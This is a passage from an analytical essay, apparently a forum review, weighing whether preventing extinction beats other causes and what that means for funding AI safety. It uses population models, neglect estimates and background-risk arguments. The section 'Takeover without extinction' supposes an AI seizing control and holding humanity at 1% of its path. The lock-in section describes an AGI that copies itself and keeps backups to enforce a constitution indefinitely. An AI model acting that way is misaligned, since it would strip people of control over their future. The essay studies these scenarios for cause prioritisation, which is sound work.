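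The Barro-Becker calibration instead has a constant population. If 8 billion people were alive at any time until the last stars burned out, in about 10 trillion years, around 10^21 people would live. The package would add about 275 million lives per $100 in that world. So a donor who thinks the future will be either like this or Malthusian should credit the package with no more than 275 million lives per $100, even though the expected number of people across both possibilities may be 10^24. Preventing extinction is valuable in both kinds of future, so the estimates of a trillion lives for AI work and 200 million for pandemic prevention would not change, and the package would lose its thousandfold lead over pandemic prevention.

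Alexandrie and Eden could reply that the Barro-Becker model also allows growing populations, and that they explicitly assume capital can replace natural resources. If both held while humanity spread through the galaxy, a small increase in today's population could still grow in proportion. But capital would then have to keep replacing natural resources at a scale where energy and matter are much more likely to run short.

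They say nobody should take the estimate literally, and they question whether the fertility model will hold indefinitely, since cloning, sex selection or perhaps mind uploading could change how people reproduce. They also accept that combining nets with investment is unusual and may be politically impractical. They claim only that something other than extinction prevention may have large effects on the long-run population, not that the package is among the best uses of money.

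Whether bed nets alone have a lasting effect depends on the fertility model, so the calculation doesn't show that they beat extinction work either. If customs fix the number of children per family, the whole population increase persists without added capital, and nets do nine times as much per dollar as the package of nets and capital because they cost a ninth as much. In the other two models, the effect partly or wholly fades.

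### Land and space settlement

If natural resources limit the population in the long run, a donor could try to increase the supply of resources. In the Malthusian model, a permanent 1% increase in the limiting resource makes the population 1% larger. Alexandrie and Eden give arable land as an example. If the amount of farmland limits the population, preventing its permanent destruction has a long-term value ratio of 1, the same as preventing extinction. This is why they reject Priority of saving lives even in the model where the population recovers from catastrophes. The example assumes that nobody can restore the land later and that farmland remains the limit. If people learn to grow food without soil and run short of energy instead, the lost land will have little effect on the size of the population.

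Their other example is settling distant galaxies. They cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that, because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If the number of galaxies eventually limits the population, starting a year earlier would permanently raise the population by that fraction.

An action that speeds up settlement but does almost nothing for people alive now could have a ratio well above 1. But the ratio applies only to causes that policymakers already fund, so Alexandrie and Eden must assume that governments spend something on space expansion, perhaps because they care a little about the far future. They also note that earlier work by Ord and by the philosopher Nick Bostrom generally found extinction prevention much more cost-effective.

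Grilo thinks earlier work is less conclusive than it seems. The estimated rate at which galaxies become unreachable is well founded, but the comparison also depends on how much extinction risk or delay a given sum of money can remove. He notes that the earlier authors assumed those quantities instead of estimating them.

He also draws on *Summary thread*, a 2025 forum discussion of the Oxford volume, in which Ord distinguishes changes whose value grows with both the length and the average value of humanity's future from changes whose value grows with only one of them. The value of reducing existential risk grows with both. The value of reaching every milestone a year earlier, with the end date unchanged, doesn't grow as the future gets longer, so doing this rarely competes with reducing existential risk. Grilo argues that Bostrom analysed that kind of change, whereas reaching more galaxies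 raises the value of the whole future by a fixed proportion.

A proportional gain can still be very small. If nearly all future lives depend on reaching other galaxies, starting settlement a year earlier is worth about as much as lowering the risk of extinction by one in five billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety work achieves that reduction for $20,000, pandemic prevention for about $100 million, and asteroid detection for about $70 billion. Speeding up settlement by a year would have to cost less than $20,000 to be a better purchase than all three.

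## What the result means for spending on AI risk

Alexandrie and Eden list AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a possible cause of global catastrophe, but they don't estimate the danger or discuss any way to reduce it. They mention AI again when they ask whether resources could once more limit the population, noting that growth in machine labour might eventually be constrained by energy or land. That possibility supports the long-run argument, because a population held down by scarce resources recovers from its losses.

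### Machine labour and scarce resources

If machines could do every job and factories could build as many machines as anyone wanted, output would grow until something nobody can manufacture ran short. People would live mostly on income from what they owned, not on wages. After a catastrophe, the survivors could afford more children, as in the Malthusian model. Raising them would cost little in lost pay, so the effect that deepens large losses in the Barro-Becker calibration would mostly disappear.

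The population could also recover much sooner than it would through selection. If it recovered fully within a century, and extinction risk were 1% per century, the ratio for a smaller catastrophe would be about 0.01, so preventing extinction would do 100 times as much good per dollar. If a donor funds AI safety because she expects AI to transform the economy, that expectation also gives her a reason to doubt Alexandrie and Eden's challenge.

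The reason is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of energy could limit the number of machines without limiting the number of people. If families wanted 1.6 children each no matter how rich they became, the human population would keep shrinking even as the machine economy grew rapidly, and the losses from a war would last. Resource limits lead to recovery only if richer people have more children, or if the machines count as lives.

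### Takeover without extinction

An AI system could also take control of the world and leave most people alive. Alexandrie and Eden don't consider this case, but their ratio can be applied to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people die in the takeover and the AI then keeps the human population at 1% of what it would otherwise have been. About 99% of all present and future lives are lost, compared with 10% of present lives, so the ratio is 9.9.

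| Present lives lost | Later population, as a share of its expected path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (extinction) | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.98 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 1% | 99 |

The ratio rises as the takeover becomes less deadly, since policymakers who count only present lives would do less to prevent it. If nobody died, they would spend nothing, and the derivation would no longer apply. Malthusian recovery doesn't lower these figures either, because the population could grow only as far as its resources allowed, and the AI would control those resources.

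A real safety programme would probably make both takeover and extinction less likely. If it lowered the probability of each by the same amount, about 91% of the present lives it saved would come from averting extinction. Its average ratio would then be 1.8, which is lower than 9.9 but still well above 1.

So Alexandrie and Eden's result about extinction doesn't carry over to existential risk from AI as a whole. They challenge only donors who fund AI safety solely because everyone might die, and many people fear other outcomes too. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of an AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

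### If digital minds count

Extinction has a ratio of 1 on the assumption that no lives of value follow it. If an AI killed everyone, the AI systems would still be there, and some of them might be conscious. If they had 40% as many good lives as there would otherwise have been, the catastrophe would reduce the number of good lives by 60%, and its ratio would be 0.6. If their lives were bad, the ratio would be above 1. A pandemic that killed everyone before anyone had built such systems would still have a ratio of 1.

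A donor therefore has to decide whose survival she cares about. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who wanted only to preserve a civilization of human origin would have no reason to fund AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), because an AI that replaced humanity would continue that civilization.

Digital minds would also make recovery more likely, because a computer program can be copied. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, suggests that digital populations programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to approach the largest size their resources allow. If most future lives are digital, a war that kills 10% of people today may hardly change the number of future lives, as long as the survivors still build the machines. In that case, preventing extinction again takes priority over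 preventing smaller catastrophes. But the kind of minds people build matters just as much, and Thorstad notes that anyone who values huge digital populations might put their safety ahead of that of humans.

### How neglected is AI risk?

The ratio assumes that governments already spend optimally by the standard of present lives. Suppose instead that they have neglected AI, so that the last dollar spent on it saves k times as many present lives as the last dollar spent elsewhere. For AI, the policymakers' condition becomes

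C′ᵢ(mᵢ) × (Uᵢ − U₀) = kλ,

and the donor's return becomes kλ times the ratio. With k = 10, preventing extinction by AI scores 10. It easily beats a properly funded rival with a ratio of 2.4, the peak of the Barro-Becker curve, and any k above 2.4 would be enough.

There is some evidence of neglect in another chapter of the Oxford volume. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the US government's own cost-benefit rules to AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. From published estimates they calculate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade. They then propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows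 in a few steps:

- A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

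The benefits are therefore at least 1.6 times the costs. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5, and with a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate it exceeds 20. If governments fund other life-saving programmes until benefits just cover costs, these ratios are rough estimates of k for the whole set of measures. A k of 5 would beat a rival with a ratio of 2.4, but a k of 1.6 would not.

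But they are not estimates of k for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about 94% is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The catastrophe at the peak of the Barro-Becker curve leaves capital intact, so it would most likely be a pandemic too. If governments neglect pandemics by a factor of 5, AI work is the better choice only if its k is above 12.

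The AI measures can still pass the cost-benefit test by themselves. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious inputs, spending $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by about 1 in 65,000. They also recommend keeping AI systems out of nuclear command. Preventing a nuclear war has a ratio near 1 in the Barro-Becker model, so a longtermist could value that measure even if the war would not cause extinction.

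Alexandrie and Eden's challenge doesn't weaken this case, because the case doesn't depend on whether the population recovers. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, and those benefits alone are worth the cost of the measures.

This is a case for government spending, but a charitable donor can save present lives for less. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million people in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Cutting it by 0.5 points lowers the cost to at most $16,000 each, which is still about three times GiveWell's figure for bed nets. If we count only people alive now, AI safety work saves more lives per dollar than bed nets if $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 44,000. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a reduction of 1 in 100,000, which is too small. If the risk from AI is 5% and $1 billion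 removes a hundredth of it, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, well above the threshold.

### What a dollar of AI work achieves

The size of that reduction is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That may be a modest claim for the whole set of measures, but we can't infer from it how much alignment research would contribute.

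Some critics doubt that spending on AI risk lowers it. In a discussion of Mathers's (2025) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, one commenter observed that longtermists disagree about whether work such as accelerating "safe" AI raises or lowers the risk. Suppose $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering extinction risk by 1 in 50,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by as much. The expected reduction is then only 1 in 250,000. The spending would narrowly beat the package of nets and capital if the package's effect is permanent, but it would save far fewer present lives than nets do.

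Another participant, Trammell, replied that longtermism doesn't depend on AI, because donors can instead fund asteroid detection, whose effects are much easier to predict. He added that he was not defending AI risk reduction. His reply may be enough to defend the general claim that the best gifts do most of their good in the far future, but it doesn't help a donor decide whether to fund AI safety.

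Past spending also affects the estimate, because funders tend to take the best opportunities first. Shulman and Thornley cite only one existing American programme, the National Science Foundation's $20 million in AI safety grants in 2023. That is far less than the $10 billion a decade they allow for, which suggests that cheap opportunities remained at the time. But the figure excludes spending by AI companies and private foundations, and it is too old to settle how neglected the field is in 2026.

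### Background risk

Thorstad's challenge would reduce the value of AI work even if spending reliably made AI safer, because a world that escapes one catastrophe can still be destroyed by another. If total extinction risk is r in every century, lowering this century's risk by δ adds only δ/r centuries to humanity's expected future.

He applies this to a published estimate in which $250 billion removes 1% of the extinction risk from pandemics. If the total risk is 20% per century and the reduction lasts only for this century, saving a year of life costs anywhere from $250 to $3.1 million, depending on how likely such pandemics are. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

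Thorstad does not work through the case of AI, but the formula applies to it directly. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is a 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk per $1 billion. With 10 billion births per century and a total risk of 1% per century, $1 billion saves 10 million lives, at $100 each. If the total risk is 20%, it saves 500,000, at $2,000 each. That is still cheaper than bed nets, at $5,500 per life, but by less than a factor of three, and the estimate of AI work's effect could easily be wrong by more than that.

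The value of reducing AI risk depends heavily on AI's share of the total risk. Suppose AI adds a 10% risk in every century and safety work could remove it permanently. If other causes add only 1%, removing the AI risk lengthens humanity's expected future from about 8 centuries to 99. If they add another 10%, it lengthens that future from about 4 centuries to 9. Someone who thinks nearly all the risk comes from AI can therefore accept Thorstad's formula and still put AI first, provided the solution lasts.

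That condition is hard to meet. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from extinction and has little power over the next, so a few careless generations could undo the work of many careful ones. Thorstad's argument favours AI work with lasting effects, such as safety methods that later developers would keep using or institutions that would keep enforcing them. On his view, a safeguard for one generation of models is worth much less unless the danger passes soon afterwards.

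Thorstad's other objection is to the assumption, common among longtermists, that humanity will fill whatever space it can reach. He shows that the case for spending on extinction risk depends heavily on how fast humanity does so. In a model by Christian Tarsney, where settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, spending on extinction risk beats spending on present health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to build up each planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold falls to about 0.15%.

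Ryan Greenblatt, replying in the thread that Mathers began, argued that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely, because many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. Digital settlers also might not need a thousand years per planet. If even a small chance of such a future accounts for most of the expected number of lives, Thorstad's demographic objection is much weaker. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar point about background risk, arguing that even a doomed civilization could achieve immense value before it ended, and that a donor who expected this might prefer to speed up space development.

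### Lock-in of values and institutions

*Beyond Existential Risk* directs attention to futures in which humanity survives but does less well than it could. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. An action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ adds

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Reducing existential risk increases P, while improving the values or institutions of a surviving civilization increases K. These goals can conflict. The paper gives the example of a world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilization by 5%. The 1% gain through P is smaller than the 5% loss through K, so the world would be worse off. A government that put all AI development under its own control to make it safer could face the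 same trade-off.

Past reforms and dictatorships have tended to fade, which is why many longtermists concentrate on survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, could change this. An AGI charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original version. Whoever controlled it might keep a system of government in place indefinitely. According to the paper, this kind of lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

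The main counterargument is that any future will be either nearly ideal or nearly worthless, so only the chance of a nearly ideal one matters. One reason to believe this is that any reasonably good society might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid learning it. Groups with different values might also divide the resources of space, which would leave the future between the two extremes.

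If this is right, some spending on AI risk should go to work that may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper's suggestions include spreading power over AGI among countries and companies, setting the legal rights of digital beings carefully, and putting expiry dates on major treaties so that later generations have to approve them again. They also include international agreements to slow AGI development, which would give people more time to think about what they want to make permanent. Alignment research is still worth funding, because an AI with the wrong goals could lock them in.

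Like Alexandrie and Eden, the paper disputes that one cause deserves absolute priority, but it does not rely on their demographic assumptions. If AI brings back resource limits, the population would recover after a war, which weakens Alexandrie and Eden's challenge. An AI-enforced constitution would still remain in place however many people were born under it. For a donor who expects AI to transform the world, work on lock-in is therefore the more serious alternative to extinction prevention.

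### The response so far

Few people have discussed Alexandrie and Eden's argument in public. The forum post of their working paper led to the exchange about selection and Malthusian limits. Thorstad cited the paper in 2023 to support his view that medium-sized wars and famines could come within a factor of 10 to 100 of extinction in importance.

EA Forum's *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition* (2025) invited responses to any chapter or theme in the Oxford volume, and according to *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition Winners* it attracted 67 entries. None of the listed titles names Alexandrie and Eden's chapter, though some of the essays may discuss it. In an essay on resource depletion that shared second place, Arepo used a different argument to reach a conclusion related to theirs.

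The most detailed response is Grilo's August 2026 summary, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. He had the language model Claude Opus 5 write it, along with two objections of his own. Alexandrie said after a quick skim that the summary looked correct. None of these discussions mentions a funder that has changed its grants because of the argument.
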